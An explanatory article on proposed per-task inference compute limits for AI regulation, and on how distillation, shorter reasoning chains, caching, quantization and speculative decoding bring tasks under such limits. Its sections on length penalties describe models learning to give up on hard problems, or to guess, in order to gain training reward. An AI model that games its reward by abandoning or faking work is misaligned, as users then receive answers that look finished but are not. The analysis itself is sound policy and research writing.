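# How gains in reasoning efficiency erode fixed limits on inference compute per task

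## What a per-task compute limit is and who has proposed one

A per-task compute limit is a rule that imposes duties when an AI system uses more than a set amount of computation on a single task. The duty might be to report to a regulator, carry out a safety evaluation or obtain a licence, and a strict version would forbid the task altogether. Governments already use computation as a measure for AI, but they mostly count the computation used to build a model. Interest in the computation used to run one is more recent. It grew after September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that does better on hard mathematics the longer it computes on a problem.

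*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which a regulator compares some quantity with a set value, and whoever exceeds that value faces more scrutiny. On this account, a useful threshold is a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured. Regulators care about danger, which they cannot measure directly, but they can roughly measure computation.

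### How to count the computation in a task

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a word or part of a word. Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer or carry out a task. Training is the earlier and much larger computation that sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. Both are usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures its speed in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total in FLOP to the distance a car has travelled.

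To produce a token, a model multiplies each weight it uses by some number and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per weight, which gives the standard estimate:

compute per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Active parameters are the weights that the model uses for each token. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, so a model with 500 billion parameters may have 50 billion active ones. With 50 billion active parameters, one token takes about 10^11 FLOP and an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 10^15. This estimate is too low for very long tasks because it leaves out the work of relating each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text.

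Per-task compute is the total FLOP spent on inference to finish one task, across all attempts and model calls. Suppose a software agent fixes a bug by calling the same model 100 times, using 10,000 tokens per call. Those million tokens take 10^17 FLOP. If the agent makes ten separate attempts and a checker (a program or model that judges whether an answer is correct) picks the one that works, the total is 10^18 FLOP plus the checker's compute. A rule that counted each call separately would count only 10^15 FLOP per call.

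### What existing rules count

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, but not compute used after deployment. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, also uses 10^26. Its total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

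*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU Act, the revoked American order and Britain's non-statutory code of practice for frontier AI, and found that none of them attaches an obligation to inference. California's definition, which was not part of the comparison, follows the same pattern.

A training threshold applies once per model, usually to a large company that planned the training run months ahead. A per-task limit would apply to whoever runs the task, every time they run it, and would be far lower. The bug fix at 10^17 FLOP uses a hundred-millionth of the EU figure. Someone would also have to track compute use while the model runs. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not.

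Some rules and proposals cover inference by setting thresholds for hardware speed. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the revoked order also covered computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second with fast internal networking. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on inference, next to a cap of 10^27 FLOP on training. A speed cap limits operations per second rather than the total used on a task. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s performs 3.6 × 10^23 operations in an hour, and a cluster a thousand times slower performs the same number in six weeks. If both clusters run the same task with that many operations, the per-task compute is identical, but a speed cap treats them differently.

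Aguirre also defines "output compute" as all the computation that could have affected a given output. This comes close to a per-task count, but it includes training, which makes up nearly all of the total. An answer that takes 10^15 FLOP from a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has an output compute only negligibly above 10^25 FLOP.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tabulates the thresholds in eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four give figures, none of which is an amount per task. Their outright bans on training begin between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and one proposal bans post-training from 10^23 FLOP. Bans based on computing speed begin at 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP/s.

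### Converting inference into training compute

The closest proposal to a per-task limit comes from Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They argue that extra computation on each request can make a model more capable, and that training thresholds ignore this computation. They would keep the training threshold but include inference compute in it.

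Pistillo and Villalobos measure "inference compute per request". They compare each model with a baseline, the inference compute of a model whose developer scaled its size and training data in proportion. This baseline rises with the square root of training compute. A regulator would count how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) the model's actual inference compute lies above the baseline, then convert the excess into orders of magnitude of training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that two to three orders of magnitude of extra inference compute are equivalent to about two of training compute. The law would cover the model if its adjusted training compute exceeded the legal threshold.

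Pistillo and Villalobos give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, with a baseline of about 10^11 FLOP for inference. When the developer raises inference to 10^15 FLOP per request, they count this as three orders of magnitude of excess, equivalent to two orders of magnitude of training compute. The model is therefore treated as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP, which puts it over the EU threshold of 10^25. The adjustment multiplies training compute by 100, whereas adding 10^15 FLOP to 10^24 would change the total by only one part in a billion.

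Going from 10^11 to 10^15 is an increase of four orders of magnitude, not three. An increase of three would reach 10^14, the figure Pistillo and Villalobos use a few pages earlier to illustrate an increase of that size. The error does not affect the conclusion, since even one order of magnitude more training compute would bring this model up to the EU threshold.

The baseline is a bigger problem, because 10^11 FLOP "per request" is really about the compute for one token, and hardly any request ends after one token. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token of training text, and a common rule of thumb is twenty tokens of text per parameter. A training run of 10^24 FLOP therefore gives a model of about 90 billion parameters. At an estimated two FLOP per parameter, that model uses roughly 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

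| Length of answer | Inference compute | Orders of magnitude above 10^11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10^11 FLOP | 0 |
| 1,000 tokens | 10^14 FLOP | 3 |
| 10,000 tokens | 10^15 FLOP | 4 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 10^17 FLOP | 6 |

Read literally, the rule would push this model over the EU threshold as soon as it wrote a reply of 1,000 tokens, about 750 words. Pistillo and Villalobos can't have intended that. The evidence behind their conversion comes partly from experiments in which a model made many attempts at a problem and kept the best, so the unit was a whole attempt. A baseline of one ordinary answer would match that evidence better. If an ordinary answer is 1,000 tokens, the baseline is 10^14 FLOP, and a request would have to use three orders of magnitude more, 10^17 FLOP or a million tokens, to cross the threshold. That is a much more plausible point at which to begin scrutiny, though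 someone would have to define an ordinary answer and revise that definition as models change.

Pistillo and Villalobos call the example purely illustrative and say that the exchange rate could differ between tasks. They add that developers may rarely find it worthwhile to substitute heavy inference for training, because it makes every interaction more expensive. In mathematics and coding, however, they say that the gains continue for longer, and that increasing inference compute by five to six orders of magnitude has the same effect as increasing training compute by three to four. Models trained with as little as 10^22 FLOP could then matter, and the hundreds of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP are already more than a regulator could easily monitor.

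Even with a repaired baseline, the scheme is not quite a per-task limit. The consequence of a heavy request falls on the model and its developer, and the amount of inference per request that triggers it is higher for models further below the training threshold. But like a per-task limit, the scheme requires someone to measure the inference used for each request.

Other proposals combine training and inference compute more loosely. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a single index, a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) proposes that cloud providers track inference compute and report any customer whose use passes some level above the model's training compute, unless the customer is trusted or authorised. That level is very high for a single task. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10^11 FLOP per token,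 it would be at least ten trillion tokens, or ten million bug fixes of the size above, so the rule would mostly catch industrial-scale use. The paper acknowledges that the scheme is intrusive, because the provider has to learn something about what the computation was for, and that it might fail if dangerous results turn out not to need extraordinary amounts of compute.

### Regulating models or regulating uses

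In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that inference belongs in a threshold. He observes that the present framework aims to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A training threshold sorts models into two groups, regardless of who runs them. If the threshold includes inference, a model's classification depends on what a user does with it. Ord calls this a different and more challenging kind of threshold.

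Ord's own suggestion avoids this by applying thresholds to the model, so no one has to count the FLOP used in a task. The existing threshold of 10^26 FLOP of pre-training (the main training run) would stay, and a second, lower one, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, would cover models that developers have trained further to benefit from heavy inference. Ord says this would add complexity and leave fewer bright lines, since a regulator would have to judge whether a model's later training was of the relevant kind.

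The revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), keeps the second threshold but omits the remark about objects and uses. It also reaches a milder conclusion, that compute thresholds need not be abandoned because the most capable models will probably still use a great deal of training compute. Ord adds that regulators could rely more on tests of what a model can do, assuming it has a large inference budget. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to account for inference compute.

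How much weight Ord's warning about regulating uses should carry depends on what the rule is for. Many laws regulate uses, and most countries have speed limits for journeys as well as registration for cars. But Ord's point does show that a per-task limit could not simply be a training threshold with a different number, because the duty would fall on different people and the same model would be covered in some uses but not others.

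### Counting steps instead of FLOP

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), IBM researcher Osogami argues on four grounds that inference compute is the wrong quantity to limit for AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions.

One objection is that scaling laws for inference, which relate compute to performance, are much less settled than those for training and vary with the method, the model and the difficulty of the task. A regulator who sets a limit of 10^18 FLOP therefore can't say with confidence what level of performance it allows. Another objection is that several parties may run the same agent on the same problem, perhaps without knowing of each other. If the agent's search is partly random, the chance that one of them succeeds (or finds a harmful shortcut) rises with the number of parties, even though no single party uses more compute. Osogami also asks what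 counts as a single run of inference, since an agent can store its results for a different agent to use later. Finally, agents that keep learning make inference harder to distinguish from training. An agent may search at length for a good sequence of steps and then adjust its own weights so that it can produce the whole sequence in one step, with little computation.

The objections about parallel runs and stored results arise because it is hard to say where a task begins and ends. A careful definition could reduce these problems but not remove them. Learning is harder to address with a definition, because the later runs really do use less computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that compute per inference might be a useful extra indicator of capability, but points out that developers rarely publish the data needed to estimate it.

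Osogami would limit the number of consecutive actions that an agent takes without human involvement. Osogami reasons by induction that if experience shows that all sequences of, say, 99 actions carry very low risk, then sequences of 100 are acceptable, so the limit can rise as evidence accumulates. Only actions with real outside effects, such as calls to other software or dealings with people, need to be counted, not each token of the agent's reasoning. A developer would give the regulator a list of the actions open to the agent, a proposed limit with an account of how to measure it, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. An agent that reached its limit would stop or consult a human. For groups of agents, the count would cover a graph of all their actions.

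A limit on steps has a clear advantage over a limit on FLOP: it does not loosen when a model needs less compute for each action. But a more capable agent may get more done in the same number of actions, and developers would define for themselves what counts as one action, subject to review. Osogami also admits to having no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance, so a limit on steps has its own version of the problem with parallel runs.

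### Two purposes of a limit

A per-task limit could serve either of two purposes. It could mark the point at which AI reaches a fixed dangerous capability, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon. The right limit then depends on the task's required compute, the least per-task compute with which any available model reaches a stated success rate. Or it could identify the most advanced uses of AI at a given time, on the theory that unfamiliar dangers will show up there first. The right limit then depends on how much compute the heaviest users consume.

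Training thresholds can be tied to a fixed level of performance or to the most advanced models. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, took the first approach. It covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Aguirre's proposal is similar, since an international agency could lower the caps to compensate for better algorithms. The EU takes the second approach. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. This standard changes whenever the best models do, although the 10^25 figure stays the same until the Commission amends it.

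A fixed limit is a per-task compute figure that stays the same as technology changes. Whether the figure becomes too high or too low depends on the limit's purpose. Suppose the limit is 10^18 FLOP. If its purpose is to catch a particular dangerous task, it becomes too high once some model can do that task with 10^17 FLOP. If its purpose is to pick out the most advanced work, it becomes too low once ordinary office work uses 10^18 FLOP.

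## How efficiency gains bring a task under a fixed limit

Multiplying the compute per token by the number of tokens in each attempt and by the number of attempts gives a basic formula:

per-task compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per attempt × number of attempts

Developers can reduce every factor. They can train a smaller model on the output of a larger one (distillation), shorten the reasoning chain (the text a model writes before its final answer), or waste fewer attempts during search. The table shows an invented case in which they do all three.

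| | First system | Later system | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 10^11 | 2.5 × 10^10 | 4× |
| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 8,000 | 2.5× |
| Attempts | 50 | 10 | 5× |
| Per-task compute | 2 × 10^17 FLOP | 4 × 10^15 FLOP | 50× |

The first system exceeds a fixed limit of 10^17 FLOP and the second does not, although both do the same task equally well. Any one of the three improvements would have been enough to bring the first system under the limit, because it used only twice the allowed compute. Lowering the limit enough to cover the second system would also cover anyone who asked the first system for one long answer, since a single attempt by the first system also takes 4 × 10^15 FLOP.

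### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the text that one model writes, so a regulator has to add the compute of any other model involved. If a checker as large as the first system's model reads all 50 attempts, it processes another million tokens and doubles the total to 4 × 10^17 FLOP. Calls to other models are easy to miss. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) studied ten weeks of one engineer's work with the coding agent Claude Code. The agent sometimes delegated work to subagents, which are separate instances of the assistant, and the main conversation's logs showed only about a tenth of the tokens those subagents used.

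The formula also omits attention, the work of relating tokens to each other. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on interpreting heart recordings, gives a fuller count. Apart from a small term for the model's vocabulary, it comes to:

reading a prompt of P tokens: 2NP + 4LdP²

writing n tokens after it: 2Nn + 4Ld(nP + n(n − 1)/2)

Here N is the number of active parameters, L is the number of layers, and d is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside it. In each line, the first term is the basic formula and the second is the compute for attention. A conventional model with 80 layers and a width of 10,240 has about 10^11 parameters. When it writes 20,000 tokens from a short prompt, attention adds about 16% to the total compute. Once the preceding text reaches 60,000 tokens, attention doubles the compute for each new token.

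The omission hardly matters in training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared the simple estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with a detailed one and found a difference of about 6%. Most of that model's training text came in pieces of about 8,000 tokens. Agents often work with far longer texts, so a regulator who used the simple estimate for them could badly undercount their compute.

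Newer designs reduce the compute that attention needs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its V4-Pro model, with a million tokens of context, needs 27% as many FLOP per token as its predecessor V3.2. The basic formula would show an increase, because V4-Pro has more active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a later model needs only a quarter more FLOP for each token it writes when its context grows from 4,000 to a million tokens. That model activates 8 billion parameters per token when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes, so it has no single count of active parameters.

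Input tokens are worth counting separately because agents process so many of them. An agent usually sends the whole conversation to the model with every call, so the total input grows with the square of the number of calls, as *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) points out. If each call adds 2,000 tokens, 100 calls send about 10 million tokens, of which only 200,000 are new.

### Why savings do not always multiply

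In practice a smaller model may write much more, although the invented case assumed that each improvement leaves the other factors unchanged. Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, tested models on 200 problems in mathematics, coding and science. In the Qwen3.5 family, a model with 9 billion parameters wrote 4.4 times as many tokens as one with 17 billion active parameters. By the basic formula, the smaller model used about 2.3 times as much compute per problem. It solved 21.5% of the problems against 67.5%, so it used roughly seven times as much compute for each correct answer. The gap is probably narrower in ordinary work, because Du and colleagues chose problems on which models differ widely in length. But longer answers also need more compute for attention, which widens the gap again. *Kinetics* (2025) argues on these grounds that earlier research significantly overestimated how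 effective small models are when they reason at length.

A smaller model may also need more attempts. Suppose each attempt by the first system has a 6% chance of success. If the attempts are independent and the checker makes no errors, 50 of them give about a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. A model a quarter of the size with a 3% chance per attempt needs about 100 attempts to match that, so total compute falls by a factor of two instead of four. If the smaller model also writes twice as much per attempt, total compute doesn't fall at all.

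Some gains reinforce each other. Halving a reasoning chain, for example, cuts the compute used for attention within it to about a quarter. A regulator can't find a task's required compute by multiplying the gains reported for separate methods. Someone has to run whole systems at the stated success rate and see which uses the least compute.

### How long a task stays above the limit

The efficiency rate is the factor by which required compute falls in a year. If it is constant, required compute after t years equals today's figure divided by the rate raised to the power t. Setting this equal to the limit and solving for t gives the crossing time:

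years until a task falls below the limit = log(required compute ÷ limit) ÷ log(efficiency rate)

| Required compute today | 3× a year | 10× a year | 30× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the limit | 0.6 years | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |
| 10 times the limit | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.7 years |
| 100 times the limit | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000 times the limit | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |

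Tightening the limit adds little delay because the delay grows only logarithmically as the limit falls. A limit ten times lower adds 2.1 years if efficiency improves 3× per year and one year if it improves 10× per year, but it also restricts many more harmless tasks from the first day.

The formula treats progress as smooth, but required compute falls in steps, whenever a better model or method comes out. The formula also describes the most efficient system available. People with older systems will need more compute than the limit for longer, but that delay helps little if the limit is meant to catch a dangerous capability, because one person with the newest system can use that capability while staying under the limit.

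### How the unit changes the answer

A limit in dollars erodes faster than a limit in FLOP, because cheaper chips and competition between providers lower the price of the same computation. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Excluding the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they estimate a factor of about 3. At those rates, a task that initially needs ten times the limit falls below a dollar limit in 1 to 1.4 years and below a FLOP limit in about 2.1 years. The FLOP estimate is rough, because the factor of 3 may include ways of running models that save money without reducing the number of operations.

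According to a California Assembly summary, the vetoed bill SB 1047 would at first have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if those operations also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The two thresholds coincide at a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. If the price had dropped to 50 cents, a model would have needed more than 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered under the same text.

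Tokens are easy to count, and providers already bill for them. Models divide text into tokens differently, but Du and colleagues found that this changed the count by at most 10%. A bigger weakness is that a token limit doesn't account for model size. In their tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its highest effort setting wrote 26 times as many tokens as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at medium effort, with nearly the same accuracy. Yet the full run cost $4.70 with DeepSeek's model and $9.50 with OpenAI's. Which model would reach a limit first therefore depends on whether the limit is set in tokens or dollars. Outsiders can't tell which used more FLOP, because OpenAI does not publish the size of GPT-5.4.

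The owner of the hardware can meter its energy use, but everyone else has to estimate it, and estimates vary widely. Vartziotis and colleagues estimated about 250 kilowatt-hours for the engineer's ten weeks of work with their own model and about 10 with an existing one.

Some common engineering changes move these units in different directions:

| Change | FLOP | Tokens | Energy | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
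| Cheaper chips of the same design | Same | Same | Same | Lower |
| Lower-precision arithmetic | Same, or lower if the rule weights operations by precision | Same or higher | Usually lower | Usually lower |
| Reuse of stored computation | Lower | Same | Lower | Lower |
| Drafting by a small model | Higher | Same | Usually lower | Usually lower |

### Lower-precision arithmetic

Models often compute with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the same chip typically performs about twice as many operations per second, so the work takes less time and money. The number of operations stays the same, and whether the FLOP figure falls depends on the counting rule.

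Erben and colleagues recommend counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, but elsewhere in the same study they discount 1-bit arithmetic by a factor of 38 because it uses much less energy. DeepSeek counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. Under DeepSeek's convention, the first system in the invented case would drop from 2 × 10^17 to 5 × 10^16 FLOP, below a limit of 10^17, if it moved all its arithmetic from 16 bits to 4. DeepSeek's long-context figures also use weighted counts, so part of those gains might disappear under equal counting.

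A rule's wording also affects which operations count toward its limit. The EU threshold refers to floating-point operations, so a literal reading leaves out the integer arithmetic that some low-precision systems use. California's SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", as Orrick notes, so it includes that arithmetic.

Lower precision can also make a model write more. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of reasoning models to 3 or 4 bits. At 4 bits, reasoning chains grew on average by 4 to 14% with the better methods and by about 43% with plain rounding. At 3 bits, one small model's chains nearly quadrupled. On one benchmark, a 4-bit model took 292 seconds and the original took 285, even though the 4-bit format produces tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. These methods compress only the weights, so the model performs the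 same number of operations per token, and its total FLOP rises with the length of its answers.

### Reuse of stored computation

When a model reads a text, it computes intermediate results for each token. A provider can cache these results, which means storing them and reusing them when the next call begins with the same text. The model then skips most of the work of reading, though it still has to compute attention over the stored results for each new token.

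In the engineer's logs, stored text that the model read again made up 94.8% of all tokens, and newly written text only 0.4%. A typical call drew on about 153,000 stored tokens, read 800 new ones and wrote 390. For the 80-layer model described earlier, the attention formulas imply that caching cuts the FLOP for such a call roughly a hundredfold. The energy saving is much smaller because fetching the stored results from memory also takes energy. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that the call uses 11.5 watt-hours with caching and 30 without. They did not measure these figures directly but calculated them with an energy model that had been checked only on far shorter texts.

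Caching lowers the price of reused input tokens but does not change the token count in the logs. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a paper on automated research, puts the charge for stored tokens at roughly a tenth of the normal input price. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a company paid 88.6% less for the same tokens when running its coding agents. Caching can thus bring a task below a FLOP or dollar limit while leaving it above a token limit. It helps much less when an agent keeps rearranging its input, because the input then no longer matches the stored text.

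### Drafting by a small model

A large model normally writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to fetch all the weights in use from memory. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, then adds one of its own. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, proved that this leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. It also increases the arithmetic, because the work on rejected tokens is wasted:

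factor of increase in operations = (1 − a)(gc + g + 1) ÷ (1 − a^(g+1))

Here a is the chance that the large model accepts a drafted token, g is the number of tokens drafted at a time, and c is the small model's compute per token as a fraction of the large one's. If a is 0.8, g is 5 and c is close to zero, the system performs 1.63 times as many operations and runs up to 3.7 times as fast.

Energy use still usually falls, because fetching a byte from memory takes nearly 200 times as much energy as one arithmetic operation. In *Only Accepted Tokens Count*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) measured 11 models and found that the best drafting method for each saved a median of 54% of the energy used to generate text when the chip served one request at a time. With 64 requests at once, the saving was 15 to 52%, because the requests already shared each fetch of the weights. Some methods increased energy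 use, and one that saved 51% on code used more energy on conversation.

A FLOP limit therefore penalises drafting. In the example above, a task that takes 8 × 10^16 FLOP without drafting would take 1.3 × 10^17 with it. That exceeds a limit of 10^17, even though the output is equivalent and the electricity bill is probably lower. A regulator could avoid this by applying the basic formula to the final text and ignoring rejected drafts, but the result would then no longer match the operations the hardware performed.

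## Shorter reasoning chains

Reasoning models often write much more text than a problem needs, so developers can reduce the tokens per attempt without changing the model's size. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) points out that, in an ordinary model, compute falls roughly in proportion to the length of the reasoning chain.

### Why training produces long chains

Developers teach models to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a checker grades the final answers, and the training algorithm makes the text of successful attempts more likely. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe that a correct answer then earns the same reward whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000. Extra steps sometimes catch a mistake and carry no penalty,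 so training tends to preserve them.

GRPO, a popular training algorithm, adds its own length bias. It scores each attempt against the average of its group and spreads that score evenly over the attempt's tokens. If a wrong answer scores −1, each token carries a penalty of 0.001 when the answer has 1,000 tokens, but only 0.0001 when it has 10,000. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains that this encourages long wrong answers, while the same arithmetic favours short correct ones. The effect can be modest. On 100 school mathematics problems, *R²PO* (2026) found that GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens on average and left correct ones at 212. A related algorithm, GSPO, has the opposite bias and gradually shortens answers, according to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026).

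Training on correctness alone doesn't always lengthen reasoning chains. When Lee and colleagues tried it on a small model, average length fell from 5,553 to 4,091 tokens with no loss of accuracy. Their training runs cut off every attempt at 8,192 tokens, which probably acted as a mild length penalty because unfinished attempts could not earn the reward.

Much of the surplus text comes after the model has found the answer. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that separates the "necessary reasoning prefix", the shortest opening part that reaches the correct answer, from the redundant tokens after it. Those later tokens often go back over earlier steps. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found that models revisit earlier steps more on complex problems, and do so excessively in solutions that turn out wrong. But a check that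 confirms a correct answer is redundant only in hindsight, since it might have exposed an error.

### Subtracting a penalty for length

The most direct remedy is to charge for every token:

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − penalty per token × number of tokens

At 0.00001 per token, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns 0.98 and one of 10,000 tokens earns 0.90. The extra 8,000 tokens are worth writing only if they raise the chance of success by more than eight percentage points. A penalty ten times larger has a very different effect:

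| Attempt | Reward at 0.00001 per token | Reward at 0.0001 per token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after 2,000 tokens | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Correct after 10,000 tokens | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 tokens with a 30% chance of success | 0.20 on average | −0.70 on average |
| Gives up after 100 tokens | −0.001 | −0.01 |

With the larger penalty, giving up earns more reward than a serious attempt at the hard problem. This happens once the penalty exceeds about 0.00003 per token. If the model had a 90% chance of success with the same 10,000 tokens, the threshold would be about 0.00009. As the penalty rises, the model therefore learns to give up on the hardest problems first.

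*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a case of this in an experiment that trained Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, with a penalty of 0.005 per token. Within 50 training steps, its answers to school mathematics problems shrank from 78 to 29 tokens, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. By the formula above, the average reward still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, as training intended, because the reduction in the token penalty outweighed the loss of accuracy.

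A smaller penalty can fail for a different reason. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a penalty that works out to about 0.00004 per token. After 400 steps, its average answer on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, had shrunk from 5,553 tokens to 3,279, while accuracy had fallen only from 88.8% to 86.8%. After 1,200 steps, answers averaged 561 tokens and accuracy was 68%. By then the model solved none of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, a harder American competition. Based on the MATH-500 figures, the average reward rose from roughly 0.68 to 0.75 and then fell to 0.66, so the final model did worse than the original even on the reward it was trained to maximize.

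Lee and colleagues trace the collapse to the way GRPO compares attempts. If every attempt in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length. GRPO rescales those small differences until they count as much as the difference between right and wrong. Reducing the penalty doesn't help, because the rescaling cancels the reduction. They tested eight methods that adjusted the reward of wrong answers continuously by length, and all eight ended in collapse. For some of the weaker penalties, however, the printed formula would favour longer wrong answers, which contradicts the explanation, so the run described above is clearer evidence.

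A safer design gives correct answers a bonus for brevity and ignores the length of wrong ones. Failure then earns nothing at any length, and giving up can't beat an attempt that has some chance of success. Even so, one of two runs with a fixed bonus collapsed. Lee and colleagues therefore measured brevity against the recent average length of correct answers, and reduced the bonus whenever accuracy fell by two points or more. This version gave the following results:

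| Problems | Tokens before and after | Reduction | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, easiest level | 2,814 → 603 | 4.7× | 97.7% → 97.7% |
| MATH-500, middle level | 4,374 → 1,580 | 2.8× | 91.4% → 92.4% |
| MATH-500, hardest level | 8,404 → 3,986 | 2.1× | 78.4% → 74.6% |
| MATH-500, all levels | 5,553 → 2,134 | 2.6× | 88.8% → 88.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 13,298 → 8,922 | 1.5× | 30.0% → 36.7% |

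The gain on AIME amounts to two more problems out of 30, too few to mean much. The token counts are more informative, and they show that the model could drop more text on easier problems. A regulator who worries about difficult tasks would therefore overestimate the savings by looking at the average. On the hardest level of MATH-500, even the factor of 2.1 overstates the reduction in compute needed for the same success rate, since the shorter chains succeeded less often.

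The effect of a length penalty also depends on which part of a chain it falls on. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on the whole answer cut the average answer from 9,988 tokens to 5,146 and barely changed accuracy. A penalty that adapted to each step's contribution cut it to 4,367 and gave the best accuracy of the variants, 46.5% averaged over several benchmarks. A fixed penalty for every step produced the shortest answers but substantially reduced accuracy, especially on the AIME problems.

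### Training to a token budget

A penalty fixes the balance between length and accuracy once, during training. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead trained a model to follow a budget given in the prompt. They added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each training problem, with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used this reward:

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − 0.0003 × |requested tokens − tokens written|

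With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of 2,300 earns 0.91. A correct answer of 1,000 earns only 0.70, so the model learns to use up its budget even when it needs less. A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a ceiling:

reward for a correct answer = 0.5 + 0.0003 × (requested tokens − tokens written), kept between 0 and 1

A wrong answer scores 0. Under the same budget, a correct answer now scores 0.80 if it uses 1,000 tokens, 0.50 if it uses 2,000 and 0.35 if it uses 2,500.

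Aggarwal and Welleck trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 40,000 mathematics problems. The version that aims at an exact length missed the requested number of tokens by about 3% on average in mathematics and by 20 to 40% in other subjects. It was about one percentage point less accurate than the same model trained without length control, with most of the gap on AIME. L1-Max closed that gap, often using as little as half the tokens of the exact version. At very short lengths, L1-Max also did better than a model that had never learned long reasoning, averaging 46.2% on four mathematics benchmarks with 720 tokens, compared with 41.0% with 752. A model evidently keeps some of what it learns from long chains when it writes short ones.

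Developers have used the method outside the laboratory to train the Korean model HyperCLOVA X THINK. Training ran for about 300 steps with the exact reward and 100 with the ceiling, at budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another approach, ThinkPrune, which leaves the prompt unchanged and lowers the token limit in stages during training.

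### Short examples, early stopping and effort settings

Developers can also shorten chains by fine-tuning the model on short, correct ones. The model attempts each problem, say, 16 times, and the developer keeps the shortest correct attempt for training. If the short chains come from a larger model, this is distillation. ShorterBetter, a reinforcement-learning version of the idea, takes the shortest correct attempt at each problem as its target. *APR* (2026) warns that methods like this treat the chain as a whole and may remove steps that the model needs.

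The shortest correct answer may be a lucky guess. If a model guesses blindly 16 times on a question with five options, it will be right about three times. Those correct guesses will be shorter than any real solution, so fine-tuning on them would teach the model to guess.

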